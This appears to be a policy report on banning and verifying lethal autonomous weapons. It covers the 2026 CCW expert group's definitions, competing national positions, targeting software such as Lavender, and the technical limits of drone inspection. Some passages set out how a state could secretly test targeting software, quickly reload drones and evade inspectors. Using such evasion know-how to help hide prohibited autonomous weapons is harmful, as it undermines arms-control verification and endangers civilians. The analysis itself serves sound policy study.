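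How each government escaped the ban depended mainly on whether it was at war when it changed its mind. The five states were at peace and could withdraw. Ukraine was at war, so it had to either obey a rule it now thought dangerous or break it. The clause meant to hold a party to the ban in wartime still legally binds Ukraine, but it does not appear to have stopped Ukraine from using mines.

Danger alone does not explain which states leave. Lebanon joined the mine treaty in the middle of a conflict, and its people have lived for decades with mines and unexploded submunitions. All the states that have left so far are in one region and left over concerns about the same neighbour. This is too little evidence to conclude that the treaties are collapsing, but the next government that feels threatened will find it easier to leave because others already have.

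A ban can still slow down a state that changes its mind. Arms control specialists call the time a state needs to regain a banned capability, once it decides to, breakout time. Finland had destroyed its mines, and it plans to start producing new ones about two years after its exit took effect. A state that had kept a million mines in storage could have laid them within days of leaving. The delay lets Finland's neighbours see what it intends, and a future Finnish government could still cancel the plan.

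## Drawing the line around a class of autonomous weapons

When Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, it knew which weapons it had to destroy. A government joining a ban on autonomous weapons would first have to work out which of its guns, missiles and drones were autonomous, and then which of those were illegal. In September 2026 the CCW's parties agreed roughly on what makes a weapon autonomous. They still disagree widely about which autonomous weapons should be illegal, and many of their proposals depend on how an army uses a weapon, so they are hard to apply to a weapon in storage.

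### What counts as autonomous

The parties discuss the subject in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not legally binding.

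A weapon has to perform all three tasks to meet this description. The chair restored the word "identify" in the December version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. That word probably excludes ordinary landmines, since a pressure plate reacts to weight without identifying anything. South Africa wanted the text to say "positively" identify, as a safeguard against error. But in a definition, "positively" could have the opposite effect, because a weapon too crude to identify anything reliably might escape the rules.

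The adopted text defines autonomy by capability. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last evening that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and that a weapon's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. Defining autonomy by capability avoids the kind of dispute that the word "designed" caused over vehicle mines. Under this definition, the US Army could not have justified keeping Spider's "battle override" mode by arguing that operators normally made the decision.

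A definition based on what a weapon can do covers many weapons that few governments want to ban. According to transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France did not see this as a problem because, in its view, the definition only settles which weapons the rules apply to, and later paragraphs determine what is prohibited.

The definition excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target, or specific group of targets, themselves. Norway gave the examples of a vehicle with a known number plate and a convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. If those people specify only a category, such as any tank in a valley, and the weapon finds the tanks, it is autonomous.

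Several governments wanted the exclusion to require that personnel had also settled the timing or circumstances of the attack, because a drone sent after a particular car might follow it for an hour and strike when it stops beside a school. Israel replied that a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China pointed out that since the First World War armies have had weapons that activate passively, whose operators cannot know the moment of attack in advance. It feared that a condition on timing would class many such weapons as autonomous. The chair's explanation on the last evening covered who determines the target but not timing.

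### What governments removed

One paragraph of the December text resembled the bans of 1997 and 2008. It called on states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. States could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those weapons when they no longer needed them. The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September, the day before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The chair said future negotiators might return to the issue.

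Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports other losses and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records further gaps that France listed at a preparatory meeting a week later. The table combines these accounts with the chair's explanations.

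| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of autonomy | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Capability decides; purpose and primary function do not matter |
| Human sets limits on targets | Weapon is still autonomous | Still autonomous, unless personnel determine a specific target or group |
| Making, stockpiling and transfer | States refrain if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph deleted |
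| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |
| Law that control must serve | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | States give ethical considerations due regard | Reference deleted |
| Weapon changes its own mission parameters | No significant change without a human | Left for further discussion |

The last row matters for weapons that learn. If their software can widen the search area or add a type of target, they can exceed the limits a commander set before launch.

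### The two tiers and human control

The December text still takes a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". The second tier allows all other autonomous weapons, subject to conditions.

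Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so the first tier adds little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for extra prohibitions so that the text would do more than restate existing law. It still wanted to keep the paragraph on anticipating effects, which explains how an existing rule applies to autonomous weapons.

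Most of the practical detail was in the second tier, in paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement made during the final session, lists its four parts:

- A responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful.
- Limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
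- Assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.
- A way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Suppose a commander sends ten drones against enemy artillery. She restricts them to attacking howitzers within four square kilometres of farmland during the next 30 minutes. Each drone may attack only once, and she can call them back by radio. That would fit paragraph 36, even though each drone picks its own howitzer and no human approves the choice. Human control in this sense means control over the limits of an attack. Italy similarly described the adopted version as control that humans exercise "directly or indirectly".

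The ICRC wanted a stricter limit on targets, which earlier drafts had included. This limit would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only for a time. For example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon finds it.

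Governments also argued about where to put the word "human". The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the chair and the United States, speaking after the adoption, referred to control and human judgement. Britain had preferred the second wording because it held that humans exercise judgement, while states put measures of control over their systems. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. The difference could matter for a software limit that stops a drone at a map boundary, which is a form of control even if no human is watching when it takes effect. Panama complained afterwards that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

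### Candidates for a ban

The broadest proposal is to ban all autonomous weapons that lack human control. In September 2025, 39 states called for negotiations on a two-tier instrument that would prohibit systems without context-appropriate control, among others, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy. How much this would ban depends on what counts as control. Every weapon that meets the GGE's definition would be illegal if a human had to approve each target, but most could be lawful if setting limits were enough, as in paragraph 36.

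The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its draft covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same phrase the Mine Ban Treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. It also covers weapons whose target profile represents a person in some other way. Sri Lanka, the Holy See and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also want such a ban. Human Rights Watch agrees but was willing to leave the matter to later negotiations.

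The ICRC mainly argues that wounded or surrendering fighters are protected, and that software would have to recognise this in the middle of a battle. A tank, by contrast, remains a military object whatever its crew intends. The ICRC also expects that police forces and criminals would get hold of such weapons. The ban would not end machine-selected killing, because people also die when a drone attacks their truck. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, but they become protected when they surrender, which is harder to detect in a person on foot than the ICRC's critics tend to allow.

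A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects most closely matches the general worry about artificial intelligence. The ICRC wants this prohibition as well, and the GGE's first tier contains a version of it. But predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the software. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank may be predictable in an empty desert but unpredictable in a town full of construction machinery.

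China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is much narrower. Under its 2022 working paper, a weapon must have all five of these traits: it is lethal, it is fully autonomous with no possibility of intervention, nobody can terminate its operation, its effects are indiscriminate, and it evolves beyond human control. The Lieber Institute found no change in this position through 2025 and no new Chinese paper by early 2026. China joined the consensus in September, but the GGE's definition covers only which weapons are autonomous, so China could accept it without agreeing to ban more weapons.

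The United States does not propose banning any class of autonomous weapons. Its policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example that a counter-drone system may need less human input during an attack than a munition circling over a city. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. They can refuse, but no rule requires them to. In a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contract terms restricting fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use".

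The American position has moved more on wording than on law. In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". By September it was praising the agreed paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. In March the United States and Russia both opposed new binding rules, according to Al-Monitor (2026). After the report's adoption, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions and that each state should choose its own forms of control.

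### Five weapons under each definition

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that, in automatic mode, detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles. The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter. The third weapon in the table is a remotely flown drone. Its pilot picks out a truck, and software then steers the drone through the last few hundred metres in case jamming cuts the video link. The fourth is a hypothetical drone that flies over a set area and attacks anyone its software classifies as a person. The fifth is a sensor-fuzed artillery shell such as the SMArt 155, which the cluster munition treaty exempts.

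| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that searches for people | Sensor-fuzed shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE: is it autonomous? | Yes | Yes | No, if the pilot picked the target | Yes | Depends on what the crew aimed at |
| Ban unless a human approves each target | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Banned if the shell picks the vehicle |
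| Ban unless a human sets limits | Allowed | Depends on area and time | Allowed | Depends on area and time | Allowed |
| Ban on targeting people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Ban on unpredictable effects | Depends on surroundings | Depends on surroundings | Not covered | Depends on surroundings | Depends on surroundings |
| China's five traits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
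| US directive | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review | Probably allowed without senior review |

These are interpretations of proposals that nobody has tested in a dispute, and a government could contest several of them. China's row is based on the assumption that each weapon's software stays fixed, so none of the weapons evolves. That alone exempts even the drone that searches for people, which the ICRC would ban outright. The positions differ most on this drone.

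The sensor-fuzed shell is the hardest to classify. If the crew fires it at a column of tanks that observers have spotted, the crew has arguably determined a specific group of targets, and the shell is not autonomous. But if the crew fires the same shell at a wood where tanks may be hiding, the submunitions find the targets, so the shell is autonomous. The American directive similarly treats a homing munition as only "semi-autonomous" if the crew uses it so that only targets an operator selected should be in the seeker's view.

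### Weapons for defence

A ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would include the Phalanx, the gun navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments would accept that. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship in five seconds. A sailor who had to approve each shot would have time to do little more than say yes, and without automatic fire the missile would probably hit the ship.

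An exemption for defensive weapons, the simplest solution, would depend on a weapon's purpose, which the GGE deliberately left out of its definition. An automatic gun that protects a convoy from drones is defensive even if the convoy is part of an invasion. Some guns built to stop missiles can also fire at helicopters and small boats, which carry people.

An exemption that depends on the target and the setting is more precise. The US directive waives senior review for autonomous weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. A treaty could exempt only weapons that fire at incoming munitions. That would allow the main use of the Phalanx and would be hard to use as a pretext for weapons that attack soldiers. The exemption would still depend partly on software, since the target list determines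 whether the gun fires at a helicopter.

The December text left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Italy proposed dealing with exclusions when states negotiate an instrument. Türkiye recorded its view that the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions for self-protection if a human has authorised the parameters beforehand. The African states in the CCW also asked that the rules not prevent governments from acquiring technology for legitimate defence. An exemption therefore seems likely in any treaty that major military powers would join, and how much the ban covers could depend on the exemption's wording.

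### Why most of these classes are not categories

A category ban like the 1997 landmine treaty covers weapons in storage as well as in use, but most candidate definitions of autonomous weapons cannot be applied to a weapon in storage.

Human control is a relationship between a weapon and the people using it. A ship's crew can run the Phalanx in automatic mode during an attack and switch it back an hour later without changing the gun listed in the inventory. Unpredictability depends on where and when a commander sends the weapon, which is why the GGE's text refers to the circumstances of use. The GGE's definition begins with capability, but it has an exclusion that depends on what personnel decide before a particular attack. On one reading, a drone able to search for its own targets could be outside the definition one day, when its pilot designates a truck, and inside it the next, when he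 designates a road. The chair's insistence on capability suggests the other reading, under which such a drone is always autonomous. Negotiators would have to choose between these readings before anyone could count the drones the definition covers.

These rules may still be worth having, since a rule against sending unpredictable weapons into towns would protect civilians if armies obeyed it. But it would restrict only the use of the weapons and, like the 1996 rules on fenced minefields, would let armies keep them.

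The ban on targeting people comes closer to defining a true category of weapon, because a weapon can contain a target profile before anyone launches it. The ICRC's wording covers weapons "designed or used" in the prohibited way, so it forbids both a type of weapon and a use. It prohibits developing and using such weapons but does not mention stockpiling. The category is also hard to define, because a drone that attacks vehicles may need to recognise people in order to avoid them. Software that can identify a person is therefore not enough to make a weapon illegal. Its legality depends on whether recognising a person triggers an attack or prevents one, and changing one into the other may take very little code.

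China's list contains more features of the weapon itself than most of the wider proposals do. A weapon's design determines whether anyone can intervene or terminate an operation, and largely determines whether the software can evolve. But almost no weapons would fit China's definition, because armies have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that changes in ways they do not control. A manufacturer could also take almost any weapon out of the class by adding an off switch.

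### Software that recommends targets

Every definition in the table concerns what a weapon does after someone activates it. Armies also use software at an earlier stage, to search intelligence data and recommend targets to humans, who then attack with ordinary bombs and missiles. This decision-support software does not engage targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the GGE's definition. The bombs and missiles are not autonomous weapons either, because a human determined their specific targets.

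The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel used in the Gaza war. It generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, according to the Lieber Institute, and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. At that pace, one officer could approve 10,000 names in about 56 hours, and at the reported error rate of 10 per cent, around 1,000 of them would be mistakes. The Israeli military disputes this account and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

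If the reports are accurate, a human made the final decision in each case, and a ban on autonomous weapons would have changed nothing. The approvals might even have satisfied a rule requiring a human to approve every target, unless the rule also required a minimum amount of thought. The same rule could prohibit a drone that searches for tanks in an empty valley for ten minutes, although that drone would probably endanger far fewer civilians.

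The 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows a limit of such a ban. If planners chose the location before launch, the weapon was not autonomous under the GGE's definition, whether an analyst found the location unaided or a program recommended it. The duty to take precautions, including doing what is feasible to verify that a target is military, applies either way.

Governments could write a separate rule for targeting software, such as one requiring a human to examine the underlying evidence and record the reasons for each approval. They could hardly ban the whole category, because an army may use the same databases and programs to find its own missing soldiers or to keep hospitals off a target list.

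## What can be counted when the banned feature is software

Even with an agreed definition, a government would find it hard to show that it owned no autonomous weapons, because new software or one changed setting can turn a remotely operated drone into one. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. Inspectors could in principle read the software, but armed forces would find that far too intrusive, and they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it wanted research into ways to verify it.

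The argument rests on four claims: nothing on the outside of a drone shows how it chooses targets, copying software costs nothing, an owner can undo a change soon after an inspection, and many of the parts are civilian. How far each claim holds depends on which drones armies use.

### Drones and guidance modules in 2026

President Volodymyr Zelensky puts Ukraine's output at 10 million drones a year and wants to double it, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers, often into the target, using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine made about 8 to 9 million of these in 2026, according to *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна.

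Figures for Russia are scarcer and come from Ukraine. *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу* (Литвин, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia plans to make 1,000 drones a day. He was probably not counting FPV drones, which Russia also uses in large numbers. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and also aims to reach 1,000, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026).

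A growing number of these drones carry a guidance module, a small computer that analyses the camera image and can steer. The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, two Kyiv companies that merged in December 2026, have put their cameras and modules on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026). More than 70 Ukrainian units use their autonomy systems. The total includes drones that have only a camera, so the number with a module is unclear. Even if 900,000 had one, that would be only about a tenth of one year's FPV production, although other companies make modules too. A module for ground robots is moving into mass production, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026).

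*Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (24 Канал, 2026) describes The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, which completes an attack after the drone has locked on to a target, even if jamming cuts the pilot's link. Such guidance no longer requires an expensive drone. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a Ukrainian model in the $500 class that has it and reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away. If the pilot chose the target, neither drone is autonomous under the GGE's definition.

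Much less is known about how many drones search for their own targets. In 2024 Altmann wrote that weapons able to search a region did not yet exist, although armies might have used early models in Libya and Ukraine. Two years later, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons were causing casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Blanchard does not name the weapons, and some may only finish attacks that a pilot began. Outsiders can make rough counts of drones and modules, but nobody has published a count of the drones that choose whom to attack.

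### How the four properties hold up

Autonomy leaves some physical signs. To find a target by itself, a drone needs a sensor, a processor that can interpret the sensor's signal, and a connection from that processor to the controls. The simplest FPV drones only transmit video to the pilot, so a technician who opens one can see that it cannot attack autonomously unless somebody adds a module.

Drones that already have a module are harder to judge. A processor that keeps a truck in view after a pilot selects it may also be able to find trucks unaided, if it is fast enough and someone has written the software. A technician could therefore separate drones that cannot attack autonomously from those that might be able to. But a treaty that banned the second group would also ban terminal guidance, which armies want because it defeats jamming.

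A party to the Mine Ban Treaty that hides one mine keeps only that mine, but a party to a ban on autonomous weapons that hid one memory card could copy the software onto every suitable drone it owned. There would therefore be little point in counting the copies it had destroyed. Hardware is harder to multiply because each drone has to be built. Militarnyi reports that the companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems merged mainly because demand for cameras and autonomy systems exceeded what they could make. The number of drones with suitable hardware limits how many autonomous weapons a state could field at once, and inspectors could at least try to count those drones.

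Quick reversal is the property that holds best. A drone that passes an inspection can have different software the next day. In a large war, the inspected drones may not last long enough for that to matter, because an army that uses up millions a year will soon have replaced them all with drones the inspectors know nothing about.

Both sides of the war in Ukraine commonly use civilian parts in their drones. The Fourth Law's communications director told Militarnyi that dependence on Chinese components was at a critical level. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Molniya Drone Family Expands* reports that Russia's Molniya attack drones also contain Chinese electronics. Suppliers sell similar cameras, motors and processors to hobbyists and manufacturers, so a large order does not necessarily mean the buyer is making weapons.

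Thermal sensors may be easier to track, since they need specialised factories. The Fourth Law plans to make them in Europe and the United States, and aims to quadruple European production within three years. But it also wants to sell them to makers of cars and robots, and human pilots need them to see at night. A count of thermal sensors would therefore be poor evidence of whether software or a person chooses the targets.

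### How quickly a state could return to the weapon

In practice, this affects breakout time, which is how long a state would need to field the banned weapon again. Suppose a state has 10,000 remotely operated drones with suitable cameras and processors, and a hidden copy of software that lets them choose targets. If technicians at 20 loading stations need five minutes per drone, installing the software on all of them takes 10,000 × 5 ÷ 20 = 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours without a break. By comparison, a state that has destroyed a million mines and can make 10,000 a day needs 100 days to replace them.

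These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real army. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 drones, 20 stations, 5 minutes each | 42 hours |
| The same with 200 stations | 4 hours |
| 20 stations, but each drone needs an hour's work to fit a module | 21 days |
| 20 stations, 5 minutes each, after six months of testing | Just over 6 months |
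| Building 10,000 new drones at Ukraine's rate of 10 million a year | 9 hours |
| Building a million mines at 10,000 a day | 100 days |

The mine calculation assumes a working factory, which Finland still has to set up. It also leaves out the time needed to lay the mines, whereas a reloaded drone is ready to fly.

Fast production, as well as software, allows a state to regain banned drones quickly. Ukraine makes 10,000 drones in about nine hours, although most of them have no guidance module. If a treaty required a state with an industry of that size to destroy its drones, it would soon replace them, but few countries at peace have such an industry.

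The most important assumption is that commanders would trust the software. An army that has never used it in combat would not know how often it confuses a tractor with a howitzer, or an enemy truck with a friendly one. A $500 drone wasted on a wreck is a small loss, but an attack on the army's own troops is serious enough to make a commander refuse the software. A government that expects to lose a war may take the risk anyway.

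Testing also might not delay a cheating state or expose it. The software could run in the background while pilots fly ordinary missions, recording which targets it would have selected, and engineers could then compare its selections with the pilots'. Unless a treaty prohibited this, a state could test its software on thousands of flights without making an autonomous attack. The 42 hours would then be fairly realistic for a well-prepared state, though not for one that had given up the work and had to restart.

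A hundred days gives neighbours time to notice what is happening, protest and prepare, whereas in two days they would hardly have time to meet. They could perhaps reload their own drones just as fast, which would shorten the cheat's lead in a long war but help little against a surprise attack.

### Earlier treaties and weapons that look alike

Arms control has dealt with identical-looking weapons before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which was identical on the outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the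 warheads gave off, without opening the missile.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are examining the inner workings of neural networks to learn how they reach their results, but they cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Better methods would solve only part of the problem for drones, because even a perfect reading of a drone's software applies only to the version installed that day. By contrast, the Soviet Union could not turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 between two inspections without leaving physical evidence.

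Negotiators have also required states to make similar weapons look different. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, required visible differences between bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles and those that did not. The United States added curved fairings, visible to Soviet satellites, to the wings of its B-52G missile carriers. For some aircraft, the difference had to be related to function, showing whether the aircraft could do the prohibited job. On a drone, that might mean leaving out the processor needed to recognise targets. But the pilot would then have no help against jamming, and a mechanic might be able to fit a processor in an hour.

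The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that have both peaceful and military uses. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and to make mustard gas. A factory can declare how much it makes and uses, and inspectors can check whether the amounts are plausible for an ink maker.

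The quantities make a definition by purpose workable. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol cannot be in two places, and a missing tonne needs an explanation. Target-recognition software cannot be accounted for this way, because a company can deliver a copy and keep the original. Inspectors could count the drones themselves, but an army that keeps a pilot in charge of every attack might equally have a large stock of them.

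### Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, offers a more general explanation of why states have managed to control some technologies and not others. In their account, control depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. If the uses are hard to distinguish, a treaty needs closer inspection. If the technology is widely used, closer inspection reveals more secrets. When both are true, states are in what the paper calls a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals more than they will accept.

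Nuclear material is hard to classify by purpose, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are few and isolated, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft, and states have accepted intrusive inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became both harder to classify and more widely used in the 1970s. American and Soviet negotiators then repeatedly failed to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

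The study covers 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. It places drones in the dead zone from 2006, when cheap civilian models began to spread. Only one of the five technologies in that zone, biological weapons, was ever covered by an agreement, and that treaty has no verification system. Five cases is a small sample, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to ban. The biological weapons treaty also shows that states sometimes accept a ban they cannot check.

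Vaynman and Volpe compare military uses with civilian ones, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would have to distinguish between two military uses of the same drone. Their reasoning still applies, perhaps even more strongly, because an inspector looking for autonomous targeting would have to examine the software. That software might also reveal how the army's lawful drones navigate and resist jamming.

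For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest managing what states do instead of what they own. Other states would then watch for prohibited attacks, and inspectors would not need to see inside every drone. They acknowledge that states could respond only after an attack had done its damage.

### What outsiders can still see

Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because weapons bays, machine guns and hard points (the fittings that hold weapons under a wing) are visible from outside. Inspectors could visit bases and observe exercises, as they did under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. But around 40 countries already own armed uncrewed aircraft, and Altmann accepts that they won't give them up soon. The success of FPV (first-person-view) drones has made such a ban harder still, since a soldier can strap a warhead to an aircraft built for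 filming.

Large armed drones can still be counted. A treaty could limit their number without establishing how each one chooses targets, and the limit would also cap how many a cheating state could convert to autonomous weapons. But the treaty would have to set a minimum size or weight, so it would not cover the small drones that make up most of Ukraine's production.

Procurement also produces public evidence, at least in open societies. Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026) reports on a joint plant in Germany making long-range strike drones, and the German chancellor and the Ukrainian president have posed with one of them. Companies advertise autonomy to attract customers. A ban would end the advertising, but the work might continue. The evidence would also remain uneven, because Ukrainian firms publish their own figures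 while much of what outsiders know about Russian production comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Contracts also tend to describe guidance in terms general enough to fit both lawful and prohibited drones.

Trials are probably easier to detect when many drones take part. Testing several hundred drones that divide targets among themselves requires a range, safety measures and a lot of airspace, so satellites or invited observers may notice it. Testing whether one drone can recognise a tank requires only a field and a tank, and much of the earlier work can be done in a simulator. Even when a large trial is observed, the drones' flight doesn't show whether people or software made the decisions. Radio silence would be only weak evidence that no pilot was involved, because some drones receive their commands through a long optical fibre.

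The number of drones an army buys can also be compared with the number of pilots it trains. An army that plans to fly 1,000 remotely operated drones at once needs roughly 1,000 pilots on duty. If it buys the drones but trains only 50 pilots, other governments have reason to ask how it plans to use the drones. The comparison does not work for drones that an army flies one after another, since a single pilot can use up hundreds in a month.

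### Large AI models and small ones

Proposals to verify AI agreements often concentrate on the chips used to train large models. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers the case where training needs thousands of specialised chips and the chips have built-in checking mechanisms. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners had declared and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control.

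That conclusion holds only if developers can't get round the rules by using ordinary commercial chips, and for small AI models for drones, they easily can. A program that recognises vehicles might need 16 billion calculations to process one picture and about three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 pictures, 300 times each, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A graphics card that does 20 trillion a second would finish in 20 hours. Training one of the largest AI models takes 10²⁵ calculations or more, about seven million times as many.

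The numbers for the small model are again illustrative, and a model good enough for war might need hundreds of such training runs. Even then, the training would fit in an ordinary office, and a treaty that monitored training on that scale would have to cover universities, games studios and many homes. Nuclear inspectors faced a milder form of this problem, since a secret enrichment plant is far larger than a graphics card. Baker recounts that an early inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

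Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, propose controlling trained models and the records of how developers trained them. They score a model's risk as R = α·log₁₀(C) + β·D + γ·A, where C is the amount of computing, D is the sensitivity of the data, A is the degree of autonomy, and α, β and γ are weights. For the two training runs above, log₁₀(C) is about 18 and 25, so the small model's score for computing is 7α lower. A high autonomy score could offset that, so the formula could still rate a small model as risky. But nobody could score a model without knowing that it existed and what it did. The paper also suggests cryptographic proofs, which would show that a model obeys certain rules without revealing the model. Such a proof would be of little use unless inspectors also knew that the drone was running that model and no other.

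Monitoring data centres may be more useful for software that directs thousands of drones across a whole front, because that software might need a much larger model than a drone that only has to recognise a tank.

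## Inspecting a weapon before it is used

Most sceptics of drone inspection, including Altmann, assume that an inspector would have to read all the control software. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) asked how little of a weapon an inspector would need to see to learn whether AI can fire it. Mittelsteadt offered several methods as starting points for engineers, but admitted that a determined state could probably get around them.

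### Opening only the firing subsystem

Reading all of a drone's code would be too intrusive for armed forces to accept. Inspectors would also often learn little from it, because a neural network, the kind of program that recognises targets, consists largely of numbers adjusted during training. Yet full access seemed necessary, because an inspector who leaves any part unread cannot rule out that a program hidden there controls the weapon.

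Mittelsteadt proposes treating a drone as a set of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing. The owner lets inspectors examine only the subsystems that AI must not control, which Mittelsteadt calls verification zones. The rest, including the operating system, are quarantine zones. These stay secret, and inspectors presume they contain AI. Inspectors don't have to search them because they only need to know whether anything in a quarantine zone can send an order to the firing subsystem. Mittelsteadt compares this to an iPhone, whose maker would more readily show outsiders the flashlight app's code than the whole operating system.

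The inspector starts at the weapon release and traces every incoming connection back to its source. If any connection leads to a quarantine zone, the drone fails, because AI there might give the order to fire. If they all lead through open subsystems to a human's controls, the drone passes. The fuel system can stay secret as long as it has no path to the weapon.

Engineers can separate the zones by leaving out the wires between them. They can also install a checkpoint, a short program that checks every instruction to the firing subsystem and blocks those from unauthorised sources. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI pass on target coordinates but block an order to fire. This setup would satisfy a rule that a human must order each shot, even if the human only confirmed a target that software had chosen.

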